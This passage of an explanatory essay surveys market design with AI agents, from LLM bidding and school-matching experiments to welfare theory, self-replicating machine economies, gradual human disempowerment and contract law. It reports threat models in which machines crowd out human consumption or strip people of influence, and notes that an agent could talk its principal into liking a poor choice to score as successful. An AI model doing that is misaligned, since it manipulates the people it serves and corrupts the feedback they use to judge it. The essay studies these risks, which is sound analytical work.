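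Newer models need such help much less. Under the standard sealed-bid instructions, bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by only 3 cents on average. But rewording the instructions could still cause errors. One version, modelled on descriptions meant to help people see that being truthful is their best strategy, said that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding its exact value, but under this wording its average error rose to 8.70 dollars. It often derived the correct strategy for a first-price auction, even though the auction was not first-price. The GPT-5 models were unaffected.

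### Matching without prices

Truthful mechanisms also allocate things that nobody sells, such as school places. In deferred acceptance, each student applies to her favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. This repeats until no one is rejected. A school can drop an applicant it has kept if someone with higher priority applies later. A student therefore loses nothing by applying to a popular school first, and her dominant strategy is to rank the schools honestly.

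The older Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final. A student who tries for a popular school and fails may find her second choice already full, so she may do better to rank her second choice first.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested these and other mechanisms with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each trial, five agents applied for five places. They knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, mechanism, set of preferences and story (about jobs, high schools or nurseries). The table compares the share of honest rankings with results from experiments on people.

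| Mechanism | Honesty optimal in theory? | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship: applicants choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance: waives some priorities to give applicants better places | Not always | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles: applicants in effect swap priorities | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |

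Only the two deferred acceptance rows compare people and agents under the same instructions. In both, the agents were more honest than people. The agents were less honest under the adjusted version, which sometimes rewards lying, whereas people were more honest under it. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents often lied and usually benefited. They lied less often under the adjusted version, where their lies often backfired.

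Top trading cycles is the exception. It makes honesty a dominant strategy, yet Gemini was less honest under it than under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that agents may misunderstand complicated rules or reason too elaborately about them. The scenario also affected honesty, as GPT-5.2 lied more when the market was about jobs than when it was about schools.

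Some agents named the mechanism or its dominant strategy even though their instructions mentioned neither. They had presumably learned both from their training text, which may partly explain why they reported honestly. Agents might report less honestly under a new mechanism with the same theoretical guarantee until enough people have written about it.

Zhu and colleagues also tried simplifying deferred acceptance. With four schools, the older models they tested put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Telling the models that a rejection only sends the application on to the next choice reduced this to 0.2%. The researchers also tested an obviously strategy-proof version, which exists only for certain patterns of school priorities and asks students simple questions about one school at a time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash made no mistakes, but Claude 3.5 Haiku got 16 of 194 decisions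 wrong. These errors are in single answers instead of full rankings, so the results don't show whether the simpler version helped. The case for simplicity is therefore stronger in auctions than in matching.

### Lying to correct a delegate's mistakes

A delegate's mistakes can give its user a reason to lie, even when the mechanism is truthful and the delegate is trying to serve her. In Zhu and colleagues' second-price auctions, GPT-4o bid about 88% of its value on average. If a user truthfully tells GPT-4o that an object is worth 40 dollars to her, it will bid about 35 dollars and sometimes lose an auction she would have gained from winning. She would do better to claim a value of about 45.50 dollars, which would produce a bid close to 40. The correction is rough, because GPT-4o's errors vary from bid to bid.

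If the supplier then replaces GPT-4o with a model that bids exactly the value she reports, the same exaggeration could make her pay up to 5.50 dollars more than the object is worth to her. She can guard against this by testing the delegate on a range of made-up values and recording its bids, as Dube did, but she has to repeat the test every time the model changes.

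## Market rules that machine participants make workable or break

Some market rules work very well in theory but require more answers than people can give. These rules may become practical once an AI agent provides most of the answers. Other rules work only because people have limited time and one identity each, and they can fail once agents remove those limits.

### Rankings too long to write

Deferred acceptance requires each student to rank the schools, which is manageable for ten schools. But a freelancer on an online labour platform might have 1,000 possible clients, and sorting them takes about 8,500 pairwise comparisons, or nearly 24 hours at ten seconds each. Shahidi and colleagues say this burden is why platforms such as Upwork and Tinder use simple recommendations, which show everyone the same "best" options and leave many people unmatched.

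An AI agent could produce the ranking from a user's past choices and a paragraph about what she wants. If a home buyer keeps picking houses with large windows near parks, the agent could infer that she values light and greenery, though she never said so. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes work by Manning, Rusak and Horton suggesting that short descriptions of people's tastes, interpreted by a language model, can work better than standard questions.

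Central matching seems worth the effort, because in experiments by Hoshino and colleagues, AI agents generally reached more stable and efficient outcomes through matching mechanisms than by negotiating freely. An outcome is stable if no two participants would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

A designer could also ask agents for less information. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) describes her own mechanism, which needs only a few numbers from each agent, such as how much its user cares about price or battery life. She simulated ten shoppers competing for ten pairs of headphones. When their tastes varied, the mechanism achieved 99.1% of the highest possible total benefit. But it left one shopper worse off than a random draw would have, and that shopper could have gained by misreporting her tastes. When all ten had mainstream tastes,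 the mechanism produced no allocation because it could not make everyone better off than a random draw would. Asking agents better questions can't solve that problem if everyone wants the same few products.

### Auctions for combinations of items

A combinatorial auction lets people bid for sets of items, which helps when items are worth more together than apart. Six items form 63 possible sets and 20 items form more than a million, so hardly anyone could value every set.

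In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder a proxy that asks her questions and bids for her. A classical proxy offers her a set of items at certain prices and asks whether she is satisfied. If she prefers another set, it asks what that set is worth to her, and what it would be worth without each item in turn. The auctioneer then recalculates, and the questions continue until every bidder is satisfied. Some of the language-model proxies also guessed the values of sets that the bidder hadn't mentioned, and cut each guess by a quarter to avoid overbidding.

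The researchers ran nine auctions, each with three simulated bidders and six items, such as iPads and headphones. The table shows how many exchanges with each bidder it took to reach 75% of the highest possible total value.

| Proxy | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Classical | 10 |
| Language model, no guessing | About 10 |
| Language model that guesses values | 4 |
| The same, with one open question at the start | 2 |

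The saving came from guessing and from asking the open question, since a language model that did neither was no faster than the classical method. Guessing helps less when the goal is to learn values exactly. A hybrid that gradually stopped guessing also reached the best allocation in the end, but it needed about ten more exchanges than the classical proxy to learn a bidder's values without error.

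GPT-4o-mini played both the proxies and the bidders, so the guesses may have been more accurate than they would be with real people. The experiment also assumed that bidders answer their proxies honestly, though they may have reasons not to. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* that a similar method improves allocations and reduces people's effort. They expect any such system to need careful study before use, as an earlier mechanism for assigning students to courses did.

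An auctioneer who knows every bidder's values must still find the best allocation. There are 729 ways to divide six items among three bidders, and $10^{30}$ ways to divide 30 items among ten. The problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Huang and colleagues used integer programming, which can rule out most allocations without examining them. It works for many practical auctions but can take far too long in the worst cases.

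Taking a shortcut can destroy truthfulness. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends Vickrey's rule to several items. It chooses the allocation $x^*$ with the highest total of bids, and each winner $i$ pays what her presence costs the others:

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} b_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} b_j(x^*)$$

Here $b_j(x)$ is what bidder $j$ offers for her share of allocation $x$. Honesty is a dominant strategy, provided that the auctioneer finds the best allocation. Suppose Ann and Ben each value one of two market stalls at 7 dollars, and a baker values the pair at 10. Ann and Ben should win, but an auctioneer who accepts the highest bid first will give both stalls to the baker. If Ann claims a value of 11, the auctioneer accepts her bid and then Ben's. Without Ann, the baker would have won with a bid of 10. Subtracting Ben's winning bid of 7 leaves Ann paying 3 dollars for a stall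 she values at 7.

### When effort carried the message

A job application used to show that the applicant wanted the job enough to spend an evening on it. Suppose 100 people want jobs at ten firms, and applying takes so long that each person applies to only two. Each firm then gets 20 applications on average, all from people who are seriously interested. If AI agents write the applications and applicants spend no time on them, everyone may as well apply to all ten firms. Each firm then has 100 applications to read and can't tell who is seriously interested. There are no more jobs than before, but no applicant gains by applying to only two firms while everyone else applies to all ten.

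The New York Times reported in June 2025 that applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. This is evidence of congestion, but not of worse hiring. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) found stronger evidence of harm to hiring on Freelancer.com, where clients valued cover letters tailored to the job until AI made them easy to write. They estimate that if letters no longer signalled anything, the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers can cause congestion too. In an experiment by Emma Wiles and John Horton, employers who were offered AI-written drafts of job advertisements posted more of them, but each was less likely to lead to a hire.

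Haggling similarly becomes less informative when agents do it. An hour spent arguing over ten dollars shows that the money matters to a human buyer, but it shows almost nothing if an agent does the arguing. Shahidi and colleagues note that bargaining models assume people want to finish because their time is scarce. An agent could start negotiating a holiday rental 18 months ahead and hold many such negotiations at once.

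Losing a signal is sometimes an improvement. A job seeker may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question could reveal her plans. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could commit their agents to asking every legally permitted question and passing on only the relevant answers. Asking about leave would then reveal nothing about her.

A platform can restore lost signals by charging for messages. Suppose a job is worth 1,000 dollars more to an applicant than her next-best option, and each application costs 5 dollars. She will apply if her chance of getting the job is 2%, which is worth 20 dollars to her, but not if it is 0.2%, which is worth only 2 dollars. But 5 dollars is a bigger sacrifice for a poor applicant than for a rich one. Similarly, the internet company Cloudflare introduced a feature in 2025 that lets website owners charge AI programs for reading their pages.

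Limiting the number of messages avoids this unfairness. The American Economic Association lets each candidate in its job market tell two employers that she is especially interested in them. The signals are free, but they are informative because she has only two. The limit would work equally well for AI agents, as long as no candidate can open a second account.

### One bidder with two names

In a VCG auction, a bidder can gain by pretending to be two people. Suppose one bidder offers 10 dollars for two market stalls together, and a second bidder values the pair at 8 dollars and a single stall at nothing. The second bidder loses if she bids honestly, but if she opens two accounts and bids 10 dollars for a different stall from each, she wins both and pays nothing.

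| | She bids honestly | She uses two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total of bids | 10 | 20 |
| Who gets the stalls | The rival | She does |
| What the seller receives | 8 | 0 |
| What the stalls are worth to the winner | 10 | 8 |

She pays nothing because neither account appears to reduce what the other bidders get. Without the first account, the others could get at most 10 dollars of value, from either the rival's bid or the second account's. With the first account present, the second still gets a stall it claims to value at 10 dollars. The first account's price is therefore 10 − 10 = 0, and the same calculation applies to the second.

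The trick can lose her money. If another bidder offers 9 dollars for the first stall alone, she pays 9 dollars for a pair worth 8. But agents make it easier to open accounts and to work out when the trick will be profitable.

In 2004, Makoto Yokoo and colleagues proved that no combinatorial auction can always allocate items efficiently and also remove every gain from such false-name bids. The seller in this example could stop the trick by offering the stalls only as a pair. But if two people each valued one stall at 9 dollars, that rule would give both stalls to the rival, who values the pair at 10 dollars, instead of to the two people, who value them at 18 dollars in total.

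A fee per account would have to exceed 4 dollars to make the trick unprofitable, and a fee that high would shut out an honest bidder who values one stall at 3 dollars.

Requiring a login is a weak identity check because a banned user can open another account. Shahidi and colleagues describe a stronger system from the World Foundation, which scans people's irises to verify that each is a unique human. It can protect privacy, but it would need mass adoption to make much difference. Even a perfect identity check would not stop two real people from agreeing to place the same pair of bids.

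Reputation makes disposable accounts less useful because each new account starts without one, but this also makes it harder for honest newcomers to find customers. Aldridge describes ERC-8004, a draft standard with public registers of agents' identities and of feedback from their clients. She points out that agents now have standards for using tools, making payments and proving who they are, but none for deciding who gets something that many agents want.

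### Buyers that take the first offer

Without such a rule, the outcome depends on how agents search and choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant or contractor that met every requirement at the lowest price. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches. All the models did worse when they had to search for themselves.

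In a test of offer order, the agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. The researchers estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good. But if agents also take it when a later offer is better, a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by cutting its prices.

More choice also made outcomes worse for customers. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A rational buyer can't be hurt by extra options, because she can ignore them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early offer.

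Later experiments differ from this one because they tested the order of a list, where a buyer sees every option at once. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between real New York hotels. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 differed widely in how they weighed price and quality. From the same options, GPT-5.4 chose hotels averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini chose hotels averaging $393.

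Position can still matter a great deal when options are equally good. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave agents identical descriptions of two software tools. The first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude favoured the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that shopping agents were strongly biased towards the first option.

A marketplace could collect offers for a minute and deliver them together in random order, which would stop businesses from gaining by speed alone. It would not make a careless agent choose better. Aldridge describes a similar proposal for stock exchanges, which would treat all orders within a short interval as simultaneous so that traders gain nothing by being a microsecond faster. The drawback is that prices can't respond to news during the delay.

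The marketplace could instead compare offers itself, as in a double auction, where buyers and sellers submit prices and the rules match them. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found in 1993 that programs bidding at random, barred only from trading at a loss, achieved nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as people did. Aldridge cautions that this result depends on traders making independent errors, which agents running on the same model may not do.

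### When a machine writes the rules

Designers can also use machines to find the market rules. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for the best mechanism for one particular situation. In Myerson's example of a buyer and a seller, there are four possible pairs of reports, and the program chooses a probability of sale and an expected payment for each, eight numbers in all. It maximises the expected gain from trade, on condition that nobody benefits from lying or loses by taking part. These requirements are all linear, so standard software can quickly find a rule as good as Myerson's, which lets some sales go ahead with probability 5/6.

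The method becomes harder to compute as the market grows. Ten bidders with ten possible values each could send ten billion combinations of reports, and the designer must solve for a separate set of unknowns for each combination. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that the problem is NP-hard if the designer rules out random outcomes like Myerson's.

RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces this huge table with a neural network that turns bids into an allocation and payments. Training rewards the network for the seller's revenue and penalises it for regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying. Suppose a seller has two items, and a buyer's value for each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Selling each item at 0.5 earns 0.5 on average. The best truthful rule charges about 0.67 for one item or 0.86 for both, and earns about 0.55. RegretNet learned a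 rule that earned about the same, with an average regret below 0.001. Its rules are only approximately truthful, so a skilled AI bidder might find the remaining gains from lying.

Machines can also learn rules for a whole economy. In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce described in 2020, simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while a separate program learned what taxes to set. Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than a leading tax formula on the product of equality and productivity. The workers were simple programs, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond.

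In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tested an AI-designed rule for sharing out a common fund among human players. Four players received unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to put in the fund, which grew by 60% before the rule divided it. The researchers had trained the AI to win votes from simulated players that imitated people.

To see how such rules differ, suppose one player gives 5 of her 10 coins and another gives both of his 2. The fund of 7 coins then grows to 11.2.

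| Rule for sharing the fund | Player who gave 5 of 10 | Player who gave 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| By coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By the share of one's coins given | 3.7 | 7.5 |

The learned rule was broadly similar to the last of these, and most players preferred it to the standard alternatives. But one player often started with more coins than the other three, who could outvote her. Koster and colleagues acknowledged that a rule trained to win votes can therefore favour a majority at a minority's expense.

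None of these methods can choose its own objective. RegretNet maximises the seller's revenue because its designers set that objective, and one based on buyers' gains would produce a different auction. The tax policy that the AI Economist produces likewise depends on how its designers weigh equality against productivity. Suppose one policy gives a productivity of 100 and an equality score of 0.5, while another gives 80 and 0.7. Multiplying the two scores favours the second policy, by 56 to 50. If the designers square productivity to give it more weight, the first policy wins, by 5,000 to 4,480. A better search program would find the best policy for either formula, but people would still have to choose the formula.

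## Whether an economy run by machines would still serve human wants

Somebody has to choose the formula that a tax-designing program maximises, but an ordinary market has no chosen formula. Firms make what buyers will pay for, so purchases steer production, which economists call consumer sovereignty. If AI agents do the buying, people's wants affect production only as far as the agents act on them.

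### What the welfare theorem promises

The first welfare theorem is the formal case for letting purchases steer production. It states that a competitive equilibrium, in which everyone takes prices as given and every market clears, is Pareto efficient. This means that no other arrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

The proof is short when people only trade goods they already have:

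1. Suppose some other way of sharing out the same goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off.
2. At market prices, Ann's new basket must cost more than she could spend, or she would have bought it.
3. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least what they could spend, or they could have afforded something better.
4. The new baskets together therefore cost more than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so this is impossible.

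Steps 2 and 3 use only the ranking that guided each purchase. If Ann's agent ranks baskets differently from Ann, the proof still works, but it shows the market is efficient by the agent's ranking, not Ann's. For example, trade among agents that all favour whatever is in the top row of a web page could be efficient in this sense.

The theorem also does not guarantee a fair outcome. A person with no money has no influence on what firms make, however much she wants something. Under further conditions, markets can reach any efficient outcome if someone first redistributes what people own, a result known as the second welfare theorem.

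### From one buyer's loss to a wrong price

Hadfield and Koh distinguish two harms that can arise when an AI agent's preferences differ from those of the buyer it acts for. The buyer may get the wrong goods at the going prices, as she would if she had made a mistake herself. And if enough agents err, prices stop reflecting what people want, so firms also misjudge what to make. The second harm does not arise if the market is large enough that no single buyer moves the price, and the agents' errors are independent and average zero.

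Suppose 100 people each want one lamp. The values they place on it are spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, and makers supply one more lamp for every dollar the price rises. If the agents make no errors, the price is 50 dollars and 50 people buy. Now suppose each agent misjudges its principal's value by 10 dollars. The table compares random errors, where half the agents estimate too high and half too low, with a shared bias, where every agent estimates too high.

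| Agents' errors | Price | Lamps sold | Buyers' total gain | Makers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| Shared bias | 55 | 55 | 962.50 | 1,512.50 |

Random errors don't change the price, but they still cost buyers 50 dollars in total, because some people who value a lamp at 45 dollars get one and some who value it at 55 don't. The shared bias costs buyers 287.50 dollars. Most of that goes to the makers, and the other 25 dollars is wasted on lamps that cost more to make than they are worth to their buyers.

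Real agents probably fail the second condition. Shopping agents that run on one model share its biases, just as forecasters do, and a seller who learns what a popular model tends to choose can exploit that bias in every purchase its agents make. The first condition can also fail if one company's agent buys for millions of people.

### Distorted demand that lowers prices

A shared bias can also help buyers. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies persuasive advertising that can raise each consumer's willingness to pay by a different amount. Hadfield and Koh apply the idea to agents whose choices differ from what their principals want.

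Suppose a single seller faces the same 100 people and can make lamps at no cost. With undistorted demand, it charges 50 dollars, sells 50 lamps and earns 2,500 dollars. Suppose instead that the agents of people who value a lamp at between 7 and 27 dollars will all pay up to 27 dollars. The seller then cuts its price to 27 dollars, because it can sell 93 lamps and earn 2,511 dollars. The 20 people whose agents overpay lose 10 dollars each on average, but everyone who would have bought at 50 dollars saves 23.

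The result reverses if the distortion benefits the seller. The prices in the table come from Dai and Koh's example. The gains are calculated from those prices and leave out the cost of the advertising.

| Distortion | Price | Lamps sold | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Chosen to help buyers | 27 | 93 | About 2,460 |
| Chosen to help the seller | 82 | 82 | About −1,890 |

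The distortion has to be precise to help buyers, because the seller would raise its price again if the agents overpaid by more. Ordinary errors are unlikely to have the right pattern, and whoever controls the agents may earn more by selling the influence to the seller. A preference gap can therefore be good for buyers as a group, but the example gives no reason to expect that it will be. A consumer-owned agent service could try to produce the effect, though it would have to make some members overpay to benefit others.

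### Machines that make machines

In these examples, firms still try to make what buyers will pay for, and machines only distort demand. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, consider an economy where machines control production and find a much worse outcome.

In the model, machines use electricity to produce output, which can become either consumption goods or new machines. Each machine wears out after one round. Its software has a setting, $h$, for how many new machines to build before making any goods, and the machine copies that software onto every machine it builds. The total supply of electricity is fixed, and people choose only how much each machine gets.

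Suppose there are 1,000 units of electricity, and $H$ machines together produce $4{,}000H/(H + 1{,}000)$ units of output. The table shows how much output is left for people once the machines have replaced themselves.

| Machines | Total output | Used for replacements | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,667 | 2,000 | 667 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

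People do best with 1,000 machines that each build one replacement, so the ideal setting is $h = 1$. A copying error then produces a machine that builds 1.01 replacements. The number of its descendants grows by 1% each generation, and people get slightly fewer goods. If nothing stops the process, machines with higher settings keep spreading until there are 3,000 machines that build only machines.

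The economy can't easily recover from there. The electricity is spread over 3,000 machines, so each can produce only one unit of output. A machine with the ideal setting would use that unit to replace itself, so it would make no goods and could not outgrow the others.

Whether markets can stop the process depends on what buyers know about each machine. If buyers can read its software perfectly, the price of machines that copy themselves too much can be zero. Firms then lose money running those machines, so they cut off their electricity, and the efficient outcome can be stable. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, the most faulty machines get the same electricity as the rest and take over.

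The surprising case is the one in between. Buyers see a measurement of how many machines a firm produced, which may be wrong by up to $a$ in either direction. A normal machine's measurement never exceeds $1 + a$, so a higher figure gives a faulty one away. Suppose buyers destroy every machine they catch this way. A faulty line then grows in each generation by a factor of:

$$h \times G(1 + a - h)$$

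Here $G(1 + a - h)$ is the probability that the measurement error is small enough for the fault to stay hidden. Suppose $a$ is 0.1 and measurement errors become steadily rarer as they get larger.

| Extra copies | Chance of being caught | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |

Buyers eliminate the worst machines, but a line that makes only 1% extra copies of itself keeps growing. Better measurement doesn't prevent this, because an even smaller excess will still go undetected. Ely and Szentes proved that if measurement is at all imperfect in this way, the only stable equilibrium is one where people consume nothing.

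### What the result depends on

The theorem describes where the economy ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. If the measurement in the example were ten times as precise, the fastest-growing hidden fault would need about 14,000 generations to double its share. The outcome also depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. If large errors were as common as small ones, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1% extra copies. If they destroyed the machines they caught, its line would die out.

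The most important assumption is that machines pass on their own software, faults included. If a manufacturer instead installed every machine's software from one checked master copy, a faulty machine would build normal ones. Buyers could pool measurements from a thousand machines of the same line to reveal a fault that no single measurement can. The model also assumes that the owners of electricity keep supplying it even when its price is zero and they have nothing to eat, whereas real owners would presumably switch the machines off.

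Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests other changes, such as dropping the assumption of constant returns to scale, so that machines become harder to multiply as their numbers grow. Faulty machines might also compete mainly with other machines instead of taking resources from people.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich respond to a related argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They find his argument unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Cows pass their traits to their offspring, but a farmer decides which cows breed. AI developers similarly decide which models to copy, and Ely and Szentes's result applies only if developers have lost that control.

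### People and machines competing for the same land

The economist Anton Korinek removed the distinction between people and machines altogether. Economics usually treats what people use up as consumption and what machines use up as investment. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats both as entities that absorb resources, supply labour and multiply if they absorb enough. His example uses a fixed resource $T$, such as land, together with human labour $L_h$ and machine labour $L_m$, which can replace each other:

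$$Y = T^{\alpha}\,(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A_h$ and $A_m$ are the productivity of a person and a machine, and $\alpha$ is the share of output that goes to landowners. Suppose $T$ is 100, $\alpha$ is one half, a machine does the work of four people, and each person or machine needs one unit of output to keep going.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
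| People, with no machines available | 100 | 0 |
| People, with machines available | 133 | 67 |
| Machines | 0 | 400 |

If people own the land, machines let it support a third more people. But wages fall, and in the second row a person earns only a quarter of a unit by working and gets the other three quarters from rent. A person without land would starve, even though the economy produces twice as much as before. Korinek notes that the machines in this row could even be legally free, as long as they owned nothing.

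The third row shows a working economy with no people in it. Korinek calls it a fallacy that firms will always need human customers, because machines can buy electricity, chips and repairs from one another.

He also states a general result. If machines keep becoming more productive, the value of human labour and the number of people both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- People keep everything beyond what the machines need to maintain themselves.
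- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that go into human goods.
- Machines need something that only human labour can provide.

The first condition depends on law, and the third depends on technology. The second looks hard to meet because data centres and farms both use land, water and energy.

These results assume that populations grow whenever they have more than they need. This has not held in rich countries, where people have had fewer children as incomes rose. It may be truer of machines, because an owner who profits from one machine usually wants another. But machines own nothing now, and the profits go to people or to companies that people own. Korinek suggests that large technology companies may be an early form of such a machine population, since they absorb growing resources while their shareholders have little control.

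### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy even if no AI ever seized it. Firms serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, these institutions lose a reason to look after them. Voting and consumer choice also weaken, because whoever has economic power can use it to shape politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy.

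People could lose influence this way while becoming richer. If their spending doubles from 100 to 200 while spending directed by machines grows from nothing to 1,800, they can buy twice as much but account for a tenth of demand. Firms would design most products, and perhaps whole cities, for machine buyers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would follow if machines outbid people for necessities such as land and energy.

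The most direct reply is to spread ownership. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that labour income is naturally spread out, because nobody can accumulate brains, while ownership of capital is concentrated and ownership of AI services is even more so. A public fund that held shares in AI companies and paid everyone a dividend would give people purchasing power that didn't depend on their work. In Korinek's example, the fund would give everyone a share of the land.

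Taxation could do the same, but it makes people depend on the state while the state depends less on them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process, compares this with states funded by oil, where governments can neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes. The paper therefore argues for introducing the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. It wrongly states that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, when both governments have spent heavily on their citizens. But oil states do show that people can receive an income from the government and still have little say in how it rules.

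Another reply is that people would notice and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects the prospect of powerful AI to provoke movements, counter-movements and open conflict before the slow decline is complete. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed, and Jedlička sees several possible paths, some abrupt.

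People can also redesign machines, which they can't do with one another. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists steering technological progress as a policy option, along with a guaranteed subsistence income and property reserved for humans. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly separating markets for AI agents from the human economy, perhaps by giving agents their own currency, so that people can control what passes between the two. They concede that no single actor can bring this about. If only one firm kept its agents out of the main economy, it would lose business to the others, so the separation needs a rule that binds everyone.

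### Wants that an AI can change

All of these remedies aim to make the economy respond to what people want, but AI may also influence what people want. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors persuaded by an AI have made their own choice in the legal sense, but it is less clear whether the gift serves a want they already had or one the AI produced.

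Dai and Koh show that whether persuasion helps or harms a buyer can depend on whether we use her valuation from before or after it. Suppose a woman values a pair of headphones at 40 dollars. An AI persuades her that they are worth 70, and she buys them for 60. She has lost 20 dollars by her original valuation but gained 10 by her new one. Using the original valuation treats the persuasion as manipulation, while using the new one treats it as making the headphones better for her, as a good story might. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith took the first view in 1958, writing of a person's wants that "they cannot be urgent if they must be contrived for him."

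Which measure is right depends on how the AI changed her valuation. If it told her truthfully that the headphones block the noise of her train, she has learned that they meet a want she already had, and her new valuation is the better guide. If it kept repeating that successful people own them, the old one probably is. This fits Dai and Koh's results, in which the plan that is best for consumers, by their original valuations, uses only information, while the plan that is best for the seller uses only hype.

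The preference gap is also a less reliable test of an agent that can persuade its principal. An agent that has picked the wrong flat can close the gap by finding a better one or by talking its principal into liking the first. If it learns from her satisfaction a week later, both count as success, and persuasion may take less effort. She can protect herself by writing down what she wants before she talks to the agent and comparing its choice with what she wrote. But this comparison would also count against an agent that had taught her something, so she still has to judge why she changed her mind.

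### Who is bound by a machine's contract

Serving people's wants also requires deciding who bears the loss when an agent gets those wants wrong. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A federal law passed in 2000 also upholds such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Someone whose agent buys the wrong bicycle therefore can't get out of the contract merely because software placed the order. But under the model law, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can cancel if the program gave her no chance to correct it, as long as she acts promptly and hasn't benefited from the goods.

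The Singapore case Quoine v B2C2 arose from trades that programs on both sides made at an absurd price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its pricing program off from outside market data. The exchange's software then began force-selling customers' holdings. A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were almost no other offers. It sold about 309 ether at roughly that price, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

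A contract may be void if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake. Programs don't know anything in the legal sense, so the majority in Singapore's Court of Appeal asked in 2020 what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the code. He had not set the price to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

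The majority's approach suits programs that do exactly what their programmer wrote. A language model that negotiates a price doesn't follow code of that kind, and its developer may never have thought about ether. The dissenting approach is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking when the software was built.

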